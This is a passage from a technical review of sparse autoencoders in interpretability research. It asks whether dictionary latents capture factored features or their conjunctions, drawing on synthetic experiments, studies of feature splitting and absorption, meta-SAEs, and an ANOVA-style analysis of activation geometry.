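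Each pair latent adds equal amounts of colour and shape, so pairs alone can't exactly rebuild a vector with three colours and two shapes. Such mismatches can occur in Bushnaq's groups, which have three active features on average. An SAE would need some single-value latents as well, or its reconstruction would have some error.

The matched pairs need an unusual encoder. A standard encoder computes each latent directly from the activation vector, without taking account of which others are on. The AND detector for "1 and 2" fires because colour 1 and shape 2 are present, but the detector for "1 and 5" also fires, because shape 5 is present too. Some SAEs keep only a fixed number of the largest activations, but all nine active detectors are tied, so the three that remain might all include colour 1.

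An encoder that works in several steps can find a matching. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) introduced one based on matching pursuit, an older algorithm. The encoder selects the latent that best fits the activation vector, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on what is left. In our example, all nine active pairs fit equally well at first. If the encoder picks "1 and 2", the subtraction removes colour 1 and shape 2, so pairs that include either now fit less well than pairs of the remaining values. After three steps nothing is left. Adding the single values to the dictionary wouldn't change this, because a pair of active values always fits √2 times better than either value alone.

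The difference between the two kinds of encoder extends beyond Bushnaq's example. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that an encoder with a single linear step and a nonlinearity can't recover every sparse code when there are more latents than dimensions, whereas an iterative encoder can come close. The theorem doesn't settle which codes are possible in Bushnaq's example. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) draws the same practical conclusion, that a standard encoder may miss a sparser description even when the dictionary allows one.

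A limited encoder can keep an SAE from using some combinations, and a better encoder may make the problem worse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found in *SynthSAEBench* that matching-pursuit SAEs can improve reconstruction of synthetic data without learning the features that generated it.

### Description length

If counting active latents leads to the wrong dictionary, description length might be a better measure of simplicity. It is the number of bits needed to communicate something, and it depends on both how many latents are active and how many there are to choose from. The Apollo post says that the conjunctions also have the shorter description length, but this depends on the encoding.

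Suppose the nine coloured shapes are equally common and always have the same strength. Naming one of nine conjunctions takes log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits. Naming one of three colours and then one of three shapes takes 2 × log₂ 3 bits, which is also 3.17. The two descriptions contain the same information, so an efficient code gives them the same length. This holds for any number of independent factors with equally common values. With five factors of ten values each, both descriptions take 16.6 bits.

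If we encode the on or off state of each latent separately, the lengths differ. A latent that is on with probability p then takes

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits on average. Each conjunction is on for one object in nine and takes about 0.50 bits, so the nine together take about 4.5. Each factor value is on for one object in three and takes about 0.92 bits, so the six together take about 5.5. Both totals exceed 3.17 because this scheme makes no use of the fact that an object can't have two colours. The factored dictionary wastes more bits, since it has two groups of mutually exclusive latents instead of one.

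Ayonrinde and colleagues also give a simple upper bound, L0 × (B + log₂ D), where D is the number of latents and B is the number of bits for the strength of each active one. They use 7 bits for B in their example. We calculated all three measures for the coloured shapes:

| Way of encoding an object | Nine conjunctions | Six factors |
|---|---|---|
| Name the combination, or the colour and then the shape | 3.17 bits | 3.17 bits |
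| On or off state of each latent separately | 4.5 bits | 5.5 bits |
| Upper bound with 7 bits per strength | 10.2 bits | 19.2 bits |

The last row favours the conjunctions mainly because it uses one strength instead of two. This comparison is fair if colour and shape always have the same strength, but not if their strengths vary independently, because a single number can't describe both. None of these totals include the dictionary, which is longer for the conjunctions. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave it out because its length is fixed, while the description of the activations grows with the amount of data.

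Description length can still rule out some combinations that L0 would accept. For two on-off features, Ayonrinde and colleagues encoded each latent separately and found that adding a latent for the pair shortens the description only if the features are sufficiently correlated. For the two features that each occur in 10% of inputs, one latent per feature needs 0.938 bits in total. Adding a pair latent raises the total to 0.954 bits if the features are independent, but lowers it to 0.859 bits if they coincide in 5% of inputs.

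Although colour and shape are independent in our nine objects, the conjunctions have the shorter description under the same scheme, but only as a complete set. Adding "red square" to the six factors raises the total from 5.5 to 5.7 bits, because the "red" and "square" latents are still needed for other objects. With all nine conjunctions, the factor latents become unnecessary and the total falls to 4.5 bits. By contrast, adding "red square" alone is enough to lower L0.

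Measuring description length also penalises extremely large dictionaries. Ayonrinde and colleagues compared three ways to describe the activations for one token, a word or part of a word, in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. An SAE with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65 needed 1,405 bits, while the raw activations needed 5,376. A dictionary with one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens would have an L0 of 1. The paper gives its description length as 13,993 bits, which seems to come from multiplying two terms that should be added under the paper's formula. Adding them gives about 2,006 bits, still more than the SAE needed. However, the SAE's description is only approximate, unlike the other two.

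They then trained SAEs of different sizes on images of handwritten digits, holding reconstruction error constant. The sparsest dictionaries had latents that looked like whole digits, and the least sparse ones had small fragments that were hard to interpret. The dictionary with the shortest description contained longer pen strokes, many of which could be part of several digits.

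## Experiments on synthetic data with known factors

Training may not find the dictionary with the lowest theoretical loss. To see which dictionary it does find, researchers generate activation vectors from features they chose, train SAEs on the vectors and compare the latents with the features.

### Two colours and two shapes

*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) was the first direct test of Till's argument. The data can be pictured as red and blue squares and circles. The four combinations were equally common, and each feature had a random strength between 0 and 1. In one dataset the colour and the shape always had the same strength, and in another their strengths were independent.

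The team first trained a tiny network to reconstruct the four features from a hidden layer of two neurons. The network placed red and blue at opposite ends of one axis, and square and circle at opposite ends of a perpendicular axis. Each hidden vector was a weighted sum of the inputs, so the network had a factored code by design.

The team then trained SAEs on the hidden vectors, using every combination of five learning rates and five penalty weights between 0.01 and 1. Each SAE had four latents, enough for either the four features or the four diagonals between them. Each diagonal stands for a pair, such as red square.

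With matched strengths, the SAEs tended strongly to learn pairs rather than the true features. Of five SAEs examined closely at one setting, all had latents for pairs, but only one had any latent for a true feature. Changing the learning rate or the penalty weight didn't reliably help, and neither did the extra penalty on similar directions that Till had proposed.

Independent strengths made the pairs even cleaner, which surprised the team. Almost every setting produced pairs. Some SAEs with a high learning rate and a low penalty found the separate features, but others with the same settings found pairs and reached a lower loss.

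In a third dataset, 75% of the inputs had only a colour or only a shape. More of the SAEs learned individual colours and shapes, but some still learned colour-shape pairs, and which they learned did not clearly depend on the settings.

### Whether the SAEs made a mistake

One commenter on the post considered the result a success because the SAE found four directions that can represent all the data. The SAE receives only points in a plane, and the researchers could have generated the same points from a different set of directions, so the points don't identify which set they used.

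Another commenter thought the problem was worse, because the diagonals were the data's main axes. Every point lies on a diagonal when the strengths are matched, and when they are independent, the points fill a square, which extends furthest along its diagonals.

Anders accepted the criticism that the first dataset's true features weren't the ones the team had intended, so the SAEs weren't really finding composed features. Anders also said the team hadn't noticed the role of the diagonals in the second dataset and doubted that two sets of mutually exclusive features were the best way to study the problem.

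The objection goes too far when the strengths are independent. The sides of the square are parallel to the colour and shape axes, and the two coordinates vary independently only along those axes. A method that searches for independent directions could therefore recover the features from the points alone. The second commenter was also wrong to call the diagonals principal components. Principal components are the directions of greatest variance, and in both datasets the variance is the same in every direction.

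The network's output weights also show which features were intended, because they read out each colour and each shape separately, but the SAE has no access to those weights.

### The cost of each dictionary

If variance doesn't favour the diagonals, the L1 penalty must favour them. We can calculate how much it does, assuming that both dictionaries reconstruct every vector exactly and that the four features have unit-length directions.

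If the colour has strength a and the shape has strength b, L1 is a + b with a latent for each feature. With diagonal latents, a red square whose colour is stronger is represented by (a + b)/√2 of the "red square" direction and (a − b)/√2 of the "red circle" direction. The b terms cancel when these are added, so L1 is √2·a. In general, L1 with diagonal latents is √2 times the larger strength.

If the strengths a and b are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, a + b averages 1. The larger of the two averages 2/3, so the diagonal latents have an average L1 of 0.943, about 6% lower than the average of a + b.

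Inputs with one feature alone favour the feature latents, which cost a, while the diagonal latents cost √2·a. The averages are 0.5 and 0.707. If a share p of the inputs has one feature alone, the two dictionaries cost the same when

0.057 × (1 − p) = 0.207 × p

which gives p ≈ 0.22. Once more than about 22% of inputs show one feature alone, the feature latents have the lower L1.

| Data | Average L1, feature latents | Average L1, diagonal latents | What the trained SAEs found |
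|---|---|---|---|
| Matched strengths | 1.00 | 0.71 | Mostly pairs, often not exactly on the diagonals |
| Independent strengths | 1.00 | 0.94 | Pairs at almost every setting |
| Independent strengths, one feature alone in 75% of inputs | 0.63 | 0.77 | Features in some SAEs, pairs in others |

The calculation correctly predicts pairs in the first two datasets, but it doesn't predict how reliably the SAEs find them. The diagonals have the largest advantage when the strengths are matched, yet those results were messier. Till pointed out in the comments that few of the SAEs came close to the exact diagonals he had expected. He suspected that with so few parameters they got stuck in local minima, solutions that no small change improves.

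The penalty also can't easily explain why some SAEs kept the pairs in the third dataset, where feature latents should have an 18% advantage. The calculation leaves out the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes, but that effect would have to be large to reverse the result.

With independent strengths, the diagonal latents aren't conjunction latents in the strict sense either. The "red square" latent also fires for a red circle whenever the red is stronger than the circle. By our calculation, it fires on half of all inputs, and only half of those are red squares. A researcher who named the latent from its direction alone would choose a name that its activations don't support.

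### Many sparse features

An earlier experiment gave a more encouraging result. In 2022, Lee Sharkey and colleagues at the AI company Conjecture published an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They generated data from 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space, with about five features active at a time. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together.

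They measured recovery by finding the most similar dictionary direction for each true feature and averaging the similarities. An SAE with an L1 penalty recovered the features almost completely, which surprised the team. The penalty weight had to be between roughly 0.03 and 0.3. With a smaller weight, an SAE could reconstruct the data well but still have the wrong directions. Dictionaries up to eight times larger than the set of true features also worked, although larger ones needed a stronger penalty.

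This is consistent with the experiment with two colours and two shapes, where each pair made up a quarter of the inputs. In Conjecture's data, a typical feature appeared in about 1% of inputs, so two independent features would coincide in about one input in 10,000. A latent for such a rare pair would bring little benefit. Anders had expected SAEs to recover the true features once the pairs became rare enough.

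Anders also noted that the earlier result's recovery score is an average over all the features, so it could stay high even if a few strongly correlated features had merged.

### An L0 that is too low or too high

The SAEs in these experiments had an L1 penalty. Many newer SAEs instead fix the number of active latents (L0), which removes the direct reward for using fewer. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that these SAEs can also mix features if L0 is wrong.

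Their smallest example had five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each was active in 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. The first feature tended to occur with each of the other four, which were otherwise unrelated. They used a BatchTopK SAE, which keeps the largest activations across a batch of inputs, so its average L0 can be fractional.

An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned the five features perfectly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then started another SAE from the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It moved away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each gained a small amount of the first feature. With negative correlations, the latents gained a negative amount instead. The researchers warn that a latent for French poetry might in this way contain a meaningless negative amount of Harry Potter.

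A small example shows why this lowers the reconstruction error. Suppose "square" is present in 40% of all inputs but in 60% of red ones, always with strength 1, and the SAE has no latent for it. The SAE's constant background can supply 0.4 of the square vector to every input. If the "red" latent adds another 0.2, the average squared error on red inputs falls from 0.28 to 0.24. If only 20% of red inputs contain a square instead, the best addition is −0.2.

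The resulting latent still fires whenever red is present, so it is not a conjunction latent, but its direction is tilted towards whatever usually comes with red.

A larger example had 50 features in 100 dimensions, random correlations and a true L0 of 11. When the SAE's L0 matched this, it again learned the features exactly. With an L0 of 18, some latents mixed features but many were correct. With an L0 of 5, every latent was wrong to some degree.

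The researchers also built an SAE from the 50 true features and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with the mixed latents. Researchers often compare SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations at a given L0, and that test would rank the trained SAE above the one built from the true features.

The coloured shapes behave similarly. An L0 of 1 forces an SAE to use conjunctions. An L0 of 2 allows it to use the six factors instead, but these reconstruct the vectors better than the nine conjunctions only if the strengths of colour and shape vary independently.

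The true L0 of a trained network is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating it from the dictionary directions. If each direction corresponds to one feature, most directions should have almost no overlap with a given activation vector, because most features are absent. Directions that mix features overlap with many more inputs.

Their score measures this by computing the overlap of every direction with every vector in a batch, sorting the results from largest to smallest, and taking the value at a chosen rank. The rank must be well above any plausible L0 so that the value comes from latents that should be inactive. In the example with 50 features, both the score and the average similarity between pairs of dictionary directions were lowest at the true L0 of 11.

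Lowering L0 to the right value during training is safer than raising it. An SAE whose L0 started at 20 and fell to 11 learned the correct features, while one whose L0 started at 2 and rose kept many of its errors.

The researchers then tried the score on Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google, using SAEs with 32,768 latents. In layer 12, the score for BatchTopK SAEs was lowest at an L0 of about 200 to 250. Simple classifiers limited to a few latents also worked best in roughly that range. Most of the public SAEs the researchers surveyed had an L0 below 100.

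The Gemma results are weaker evidence than the synthetic ones because nobody knows Gemma's true features. Two indirect measures agree, but a dictionary that still contains combinations could score higher on both. A single L0 may also not suit every latent. At an L0 of 750, some of Gemma's latents seemed to become cleaner and others more mixed.

### Correlation and hierarchy at scale

Real features also form hierarchies, in which a child feature never occurs without its parent. Peng and colleagues consider a parent, "pet", with two children, "cat" and "dog". If an SAE has only two latents for these features, the best choice is "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", which leaves no latent that fires for every pet. With three latents, it can represent the parent and both children separately, as long as its L0 is high enough for a parent and a child to be active together.

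*SynthSAEBench* (2026), the later benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, combines hierarchy with correlation and superposition. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and about 34 are active at a time. Of the full set, 10,880 features belong to 128 trees, in which siblings are never active together. The standard test uses SAEs with 4,096 latents, on the assumption that SAEs for language models also have fewer latents than the model has features.

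The researchers used F1 scores to measure how well each latent's activations matched the presence of its closest true feature. F1 penalises both false alarms and misses, and equals 1 for a perfect match. The best SAEs reached about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the correct labels for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974, so the information was available to a linear readout.

Making the correlations stronger improved reconstruction and slightly lowered F1. That is what we would expect if the SAEs were mixing correlated features, as in *Sparse but Wrong*. But we can't attribute all the errors in the standard test to correlation or hierarchy, because a dictionary with a quarter as many latents as features has to leave out or merge most of the features anyway.

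*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a much larger failure on its own synthetic data. Three of the four types of SAE it tested recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variation in the activations.

Peng and colleagues' simulations gave more favourable results. One set had 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, with exactly eight active at a time. Another had 1,024 families, each with a parent feature and two child features. They trained SAEs of six sizes and checked whether the latents in a small SAE also appeared in all the larger ones. With the correct L0, and judged by when the latents fired, 94–96% appeared in all the larger SAEs in the first set and 92–99% in the second.

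SAEs can agree with each other and still be wrong, but the team also compared their latents with the true features. The SAEs recovered far more of these features than the paper's theorem guarantees. Setting L0 much too low made the latents' activations less consistent across SAE sizes, even where their directions still matched.

Feature frequencies may explain part of the difference from *SynthSAEBench*. Peng and colleagues' theorem guarantees recovery only for features that are common relative to the combined frequency of all the features that don't fit in the dictionary. In the simulations just described, frequency fell quickly from the most common feature to the rarest, so a small dictionary missed little. Frequency falls much more slowly in *SynthSAEBench*, which also has correlations between features from different families.

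### Combinations missing from the training data

A dictionary of factors should still work when familiar features appear in a new combination, but a dictionary of conjunctions may have no latent for that combination. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* by leaving some combinations out of the training data. In a version with three features, the training data included the first with the second and the second with the third, but the first and third appeared together only in the test.

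The researchers compared SAEs with FISTA, an iterative algorithm that searches for a sparse description of each input separately. When they gave FISTA the true dictionary, a classifier using its output was about 97% accurate on new combinations, with the number of features ranging from 50 to 10,000. The activations therefore contained enough information to solve the task.

The SAEs did much worse, and more training data didn't close the gap. To test whether the encoder was responsible, the researchers kept each SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. This barely helped, because the dictionary directions were far from the true features. Standard encoders have their own limits, but a better encoder may not be enough to recover the factors.

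The wrong directions need not be conjunctions, and methods other than SAEs also produce them. An older dictionary-learning method, which alternates between FISTA and small corrections to the directions, worked well for up to about 500 features, where it reached 92% accuracy on new combinations, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With 5,000 features, its directions had an average similarity of only about 0.25 to the true ones, and it recovered the features about as poorly as the SAEs did.

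## Combined features in dictionaries trained on language models

With a trained language model, researchers can't compare the dictionary with known features as they can with synthetic data. They rely on indirect evidence, such as how the latents change when the dictionary grows and how the model behaves when they switch a latent off.

### Many latents for one word

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of several sizes on the same layer of their small language model. The dictionary with 512 latents had one for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three, one responding mainly to letters in base64, one to digits in base64, and one to base64 that encodes ordinary text. The dictionary with 16,384 latents had many more. The team called this feature splitting.

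Dictionaries can have separate latents for the word "the" in different subjects. In the smallest dictionary, one latent responds to "the" in mathematical prose and makes the model more likely to continue with words such as "denominator" or "theorem". In the dictionary with 16,384 latents, one responds to "the" in writing about machine learning and makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, while another responds to "the" in writing about gravitation and field theory and makes "Lagrangian" and "spacetime" more likely. A larger dictionary has over a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts.

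Bricken and colleagues conjectured that the model has a large set of "true features", with similar ones close together, and that a small dictionary merges each group into a single latent. If so, larger dictionaries are more accurate. A feature for "the" in physics writing is plausible, because the layer they studied is well suited to computing conjunctions of several tokens.

But the SAE could also cause the splitting. If the model adds a vector for "the" to a vector for physics writing, a large enough dictionary can combine them into one latent, just as it can replace "red" and "square" with "red square". In a footnote, Bricken and colleagues suggest a related idea, treating these latents as a family with two parameters, the token and its context. Their small dictionaries often had latents for a token alone or a context alone, while the larger ones had latents for a token in a context. They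 found that latents merge as well as split between dictionary sizes, which we would expect if the SAE were combining factors.

The specific predictions don't show whether the model uses a conjunction feature or adds separate features together. In a one-layer model, a direction changes the score of each possible next word by a roughly fixed amount, so the effects of two added vectors also add up. A vector for "the" would raise the scores of nouns, a vector for physics writing would raise the scores of physics terms, and both would raise the score of "Lagrangian".

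As a control, the team shuffled the model's weights and trained a dictionary on the shuffled model. Many latents still responded to single tokens, but the rest fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of contexts such as computer code. The interpretable latents for words in context therefore reflect something the model learned, though what it learned could be either fine features or reusable factors.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, showed that splitting has no natural end under an L1 penalty. A single latent for a sum has a lower L1 than separate latents for its parts, so the best dictionary, given enough latents, has one for every distinct direction in which the data lie from the constant background. An unlimited dictionary would list something close to individual inputs instead of the "true features" that Bricken and colleagues hoped for. The proof assumes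 an ideal encoder, so a real SAE may stop splitting earlier. Even so, we can infer little from the number of latents for "the" about how many features the model has for it.

### Stitching dictionaries together

Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and colleagues compared dictionary sizes more systematically in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They trained eight SAEs on activations from the eighth layer of GPT-2 Small, doubling the number of latents each time from 768 to 98,304.

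A method called stitching inserts a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the smaller SAE lacked that information, and the latent counts as novel. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented the information, and the stitched SAE includes it twice. Latents of this second kind are called reconstruction latents, and they can replace the latents they duplicate in the smaller SAE.

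Testing every combination would take too long, so they used a shortcut based on cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They classified a latent in the larger SAE as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. For two public SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, they used a threshold of 0.4. They chose both thresholds by looking at which latents improved reconstruction.

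The SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 novel ones compared with the SAE half its size. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the smaller SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%, so larger dictionaries do more than recombine what smaller ones contain. Between SAEs of the same size, 94% of latents had a match above 0.7, so random differences between training runs don't explain the novel latents.

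Some reconstruction latents were narrower versions of a single latent in the smaller SAE. Others resembled several latents, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square". Swapping groups of old latents for the corresponding new ones almost always lowered L0. Splitting one latent into several that never fire together would leave L0 unchanged, so the decrease suggests that some new latents replaced two or more old ones that fired together. It could also mean that the new latents had fewer false positives.

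However, the shift towards combinations was limited. With a fixed sparsity penalty, the average L0 rose from 35.2 at 768 latents to 43.8 at 6,144, then stayed between about 42 and 44 up to 98,304. In the coloured-shapes example, L0 falls from 2 to 1 as conjunctions replace factors. If conjunctions also reduced L0 in GPT-2's larger dictionaries, the novel latents offset the reduction.

The similarity threshold may also hide some combinations. By our calculation, a latent midway between two perpendicular directions has a similarity of 0.707 to each, barely enough to count as a reconstruction latent. A latent midway between three perpendicular directions has a similarity of 0.58 to each, so it would count as novel even though it only combines those directions.

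### Taking latents apart

If large dictionaries contain combinations, their latents should be separable into parts. Leask's team separated them with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on another SAE's dictionary directions instead of a model's activations. They trained it on the 49,152 directions from one of the GPT-2 dictionaries. The meta-SAE had 2,304 directions of its own, called meta-latents, and used an average of four to rebuild each latent's direction.

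The latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system decomposed into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Californian cities are hardly part of the meaning of "Android", but they are a plausible association.

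To check whether the decompositions made sense, the team had GPT-4o-mini write descriptions of the latents and meta-latents. They then showed it the descriptions of one latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent from five options. It was right 73% of the time on a sample of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for random guessing.

The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Replacing each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from such an SAE, then retraining the encoder, made reconstruction only slightly worse. The latents in the large dictionary are therefore, to some extent, sums of latents from a smaller one.

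The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance in the dictionary directions. This would be very unlikely if the directions were unrelated, because we estimate that a meta-SAE of this size could explain no more than about a fifth of the variance in 49,152 random directions in GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional activation space. But the result doesn't show how much of the structure comes from combining factors. If a dictionary has fifty slightly different versions of one latent, a single meta-latent can explain most of each without any of them being a combination.

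The decompositions also don't show that the network reads the parts separately. The direction for "Einstein" could be a sum of directions for "scientist", "German" and "famous", while a later layer responds only to the whole. The parts fit other scientists too, so the model needs more information to recall facts specific to Einstein. That information may be in the part of the direction that the meta-SAE leaves unexplained.

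A shared component does not rule out fine features either. Bricken and colleagues suggested that features with similar effects on the model's output should have similar directions. If the model had a separate feature for "the" in each subject, all of these features would still make a noun more likely to come next. A meta-SAE could therefore find a common "the" direction among them, just as it would if the SAE had combined a token with a context. Meta-SAEs also limit how many of their own latents can be active, so the meta-latents may themselves be combinations.

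Leask's team also tested whether dictionary size affects practical uses. When they used a single latent to detect a known property of a text, the best size depended on the dataset. In another test, they switched off up to 50 latents associated with one concept and checked whether this affected detection of that concept but not of others. Scores tended to fall as dictionaries grew, though not steadily. This could mean that latents in large dictionaries mix concepts, or that each concept is split across so many latents that switching off 50 leaves much of it intact. The team advised researchers to choose a dictionary size to suit the task. Later work uses meta-SAEs during training to discourage latents that decompose easily.

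### Latents with missing cases

A dictionary can also combine features when one always accompanies the other. The word "short" always starts with S, so an SAE can add the "starts with S" direction to its "short" latent and leave its general "starts with S" latent off for that word. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues called this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024). *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a dictionary has latents for "dog" and "animal except dog" instead of "dog" and "animal".

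*Tree SAE* (2026) distinguishes absorption from what it calls composition, where an SAE learns "red triangle" instead of "red" and "triangle". In absorption, one feature implies the other (the word "short" always starts with S), whereas red things need not be triangles and triangles need not be red. The sparsity penalty encourages both absorption and composition because one active latent replaces two.

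Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the L1 penalty without affecting reconstruction, using two perpendicular features of strength 1. Let δ be the share of the general direction that the specific latent absorbs, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. Their proof allows the absorbing latent's direction to become longer than one, which exaggerates the saving. If we keep its length at one, the L1 for an input with both features is

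1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)

This falls steadily from 2 with no absorption to 1.41 with full absorption, the same reduction as for a latent that represents a pair of features.

They also trained SAEs with four latents on synthetic data with four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When a specific feature occurred only with a more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific feature's latent. Absorption was weaker but still present when the specific feature occurred alone 5% of the time. The general feature's latent then had an activation of 1.00 when that feature occurred alone but 0.67 when both features were present.

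To look for absorption in real models, researchers asked Gemma 2 2B for the first letter of individual words. One SAE, trained on the model's third layer, had a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it didn't fire on "short", and a latent for that specific word fired instead. The second latent's direction was only about a fifth as similar as the first's to the "starts with S" direction found by a linear probe, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction.

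Switching off the "short" latent hurt the model's ability to name the letter S far more than switching off any other latent. When the team removed the "starts with S" part from the latent's direction, switching off what remained had no significant effect. This is stronger evidence than a meta-SAE provides, because it shows that the model uses one part of a latent for a task that doesn't need the other parts. For spelling, at least, "starts with S" is a separate feature that the dictionary divides among several latents.

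The team then counted absorption across many SAEs. A word counted if the probe identified its first letter, the SAE's first-letter latents missed it, and a single other latent had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. This leaves out cases in which several latents produce the effect together or the general latent fires weakly, so it probably underestimates absorption. Absorption appeared in every SAE they tested, including ones trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. Wider and sparser SAEs tended to have more of it.

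Dorrell's theory explains why splitting and absorption go together. In a dictionary that minimises the standard loss with an L1 penalty, no latent can fire only when another latent with a different direction is active. A "labrador" latent therefore can't coexist with a "dog" latent that fires for all breeds, including labradors. The dictionary can instead have latents that never fire together, either one for each breed (splitting) or one for labradors and one for all other dogs (absorption). A network may thus represent a general category even if no single latent in its dictionary covers the whole category.

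Dorrell tested this condition on an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small. On text like the SAE's training data, none of the roughly 14 million pairs among 3,700 frequently active latents violated it. Some pairs did violate it on French and German text and on computer code, which suggests that the pattern depends on the training data and isn't built into the encoder. For example, a latent for French loan words in English fired so widely on French text that it was active whenever a certain grammatical latent was. The condition is necessary but not sufficient for an optimal dictionary, so meeting it doesn't show that the SAE found one.

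Absorption in Chanin and colleagues' sense leaves gaps in general features. *HiPACE* (2026) uses the word for almost the reverse problem, in which a dictionary represents apples, bananas and pears only by a shared "fruit" direction. Suppose k specific features of strength α are active at once. Leaving out their details adds kα² to the squared error but reduces the number of active latents by k − 1. With a penalty of λ per active latent, this lowers the loss when λ is greater than α²k/(k − 1), which is 0.5 for two features of strength 0.5. A strong penalty can therefore remove specific features from the dictionary.

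### Adding adjectives to a noun

In a dictionary of factors, adding a property to an object should add latents without removing any. The latents for "shovel" should remain active when the text mentions a yellow shovel. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this on eight language models in *Beyond a Bag of Features*.

They began with sentences such as "This is a shovel" and added up to five adjectives before the noun, making 200 sequences. At each step they recorded which latents were active on the noun and counted how many of those active in the original sentence had turned off. They used five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, as well as GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The dictionaries had about 16,000 to 262,000 latents.

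Adding adjectives typically turned off 20% to 60% of the noun's latents. The share rose with the number of adjectives and was often higher in later layers, where a single adjective turned off about half of the latents. The first adjective usually had the largest effect.

For comparison, the researchers generated synthetic activation vectors by adding known, nearly perpendicular features. Sufficiently wide SAEs mostly passed the same kind of test, in that the latents for two features together were close to the combined list of latents for each feature alone. The losses in language models therefore aren't inevitable with SAEs. However, the synthetic features occurred independently, which removes much of the benefit of combining them.

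The information in the lost latents had often been present earlier in the model. When the researchers applied the same SAE to preceding layers, about 60% of the latents lost in the middle layers of the smallest Gemma model were active there. At the noun, most of these had an encoder output close to zero before the ReLU, so they had faded rather than received a strong negative signal. In Mistral, however, the values were mostly negative.

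Bolik and colleagues considered absorption as an explanation for the lost latents but doubted that it was the main one. Their Gemma SAEs were Matryoshka SAEs, which learn small dictionaries nested inside larger ones partly to reduce absorption, yet they lost latents at broadly similar rates to the other SAEs. This is weak evidence, since the other SAEs came from different models. The GPT-2 SAEs also had a fixed number of active latents, so each newly active latent had to replace an old one.

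Interference between directions was another possible cause. The researchers found that adding random mixtures of dictionary directions to the activation vectors could turn off a similar share of latents in some layers. But this didn't reproduce the increase in later layers, so they concluded that interference was at most part of the explanation.

Conjunction latents could produce the same pattern, since a "yellow shovel" latent could fire in place of a more general "shovel" latent. But the study measured which latents turned off and did not establish what the newly active ones represented. Some latents may also have turned off correctly. A latent for a noun that directly follows "a" should turn off when "yellow" comes between them, which would help explain why the first adjective has the largest effect. To show that conjunctions caused latents to turn off, researchers would have to show that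 the new latents respond to the noun and the adjective together but not to either alone.

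## Tests on the geometry of activations

Researchers who can choose a network's inputs have a more direct way than a dictionary to find out how it represents combinations. They show the network every combination of colour and shape, record the activation vectors and examine how the vectors are arranged.

### Why a successful probe proves little

Training a linear probe to detect red can't distinguish a factored code from a conjunctive one, because the probe works on both, as Olah's local code showed. In a conjunctive code, a linear probe can even pick out a group with no shared property, such as the red square, the blue circle and the green triangle. Testing the probe on new pictures doesn't distinguish the codes either if the pictures show the same nine combinations.

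Bernardi and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a small network trained to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even and whether it was greater than 4. Linear probes on the last hidden layer could read out all 35 ways of dividing the eight digits into two groups of four, each with close to 100% accuracy. If a successful probe were evidence of a feature, this network would have 35 such features, although it was trained to report only two.

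### Splitting nine vectors into parts

A better test uses the whole set of vectors. Pictures of red squares differ in size, position and so on, so we first average the activation vectors for all red squares, and do the same for the other eight combinations. We can then write each of the nine mean vectors as a sum of four parts:

x(colour, shape) = m + u(colour) + v(shape) + g(colour, shape)

Here m is the grand mean, the average of all nine vectors. The colour part u(red) is the average of the three vectors for red objects, minus m. The shape part v(square) is the average of the three vectors for squares, minus m. The interaction term g(red, square) is what remains of the red square's vector after subtracting m, u(red) and v(square). Statisticians call this decomposition an analysis of variance, or ANOVA. It assumes nothing about the code, because the interaction terms let it fit any nine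 vectors exactly.

The three colour parts sum to zero, so they span at most two dimensions. The same is true of the three shape parts. The interaction terms sum to zero within each colour and within each shape, so they span at most (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 4 dimensions. The grand mean adds one more, which accounts for all nine dimensions (2 + 2 + 4 + 1). A factored code uses none of the four interaction dimensions.

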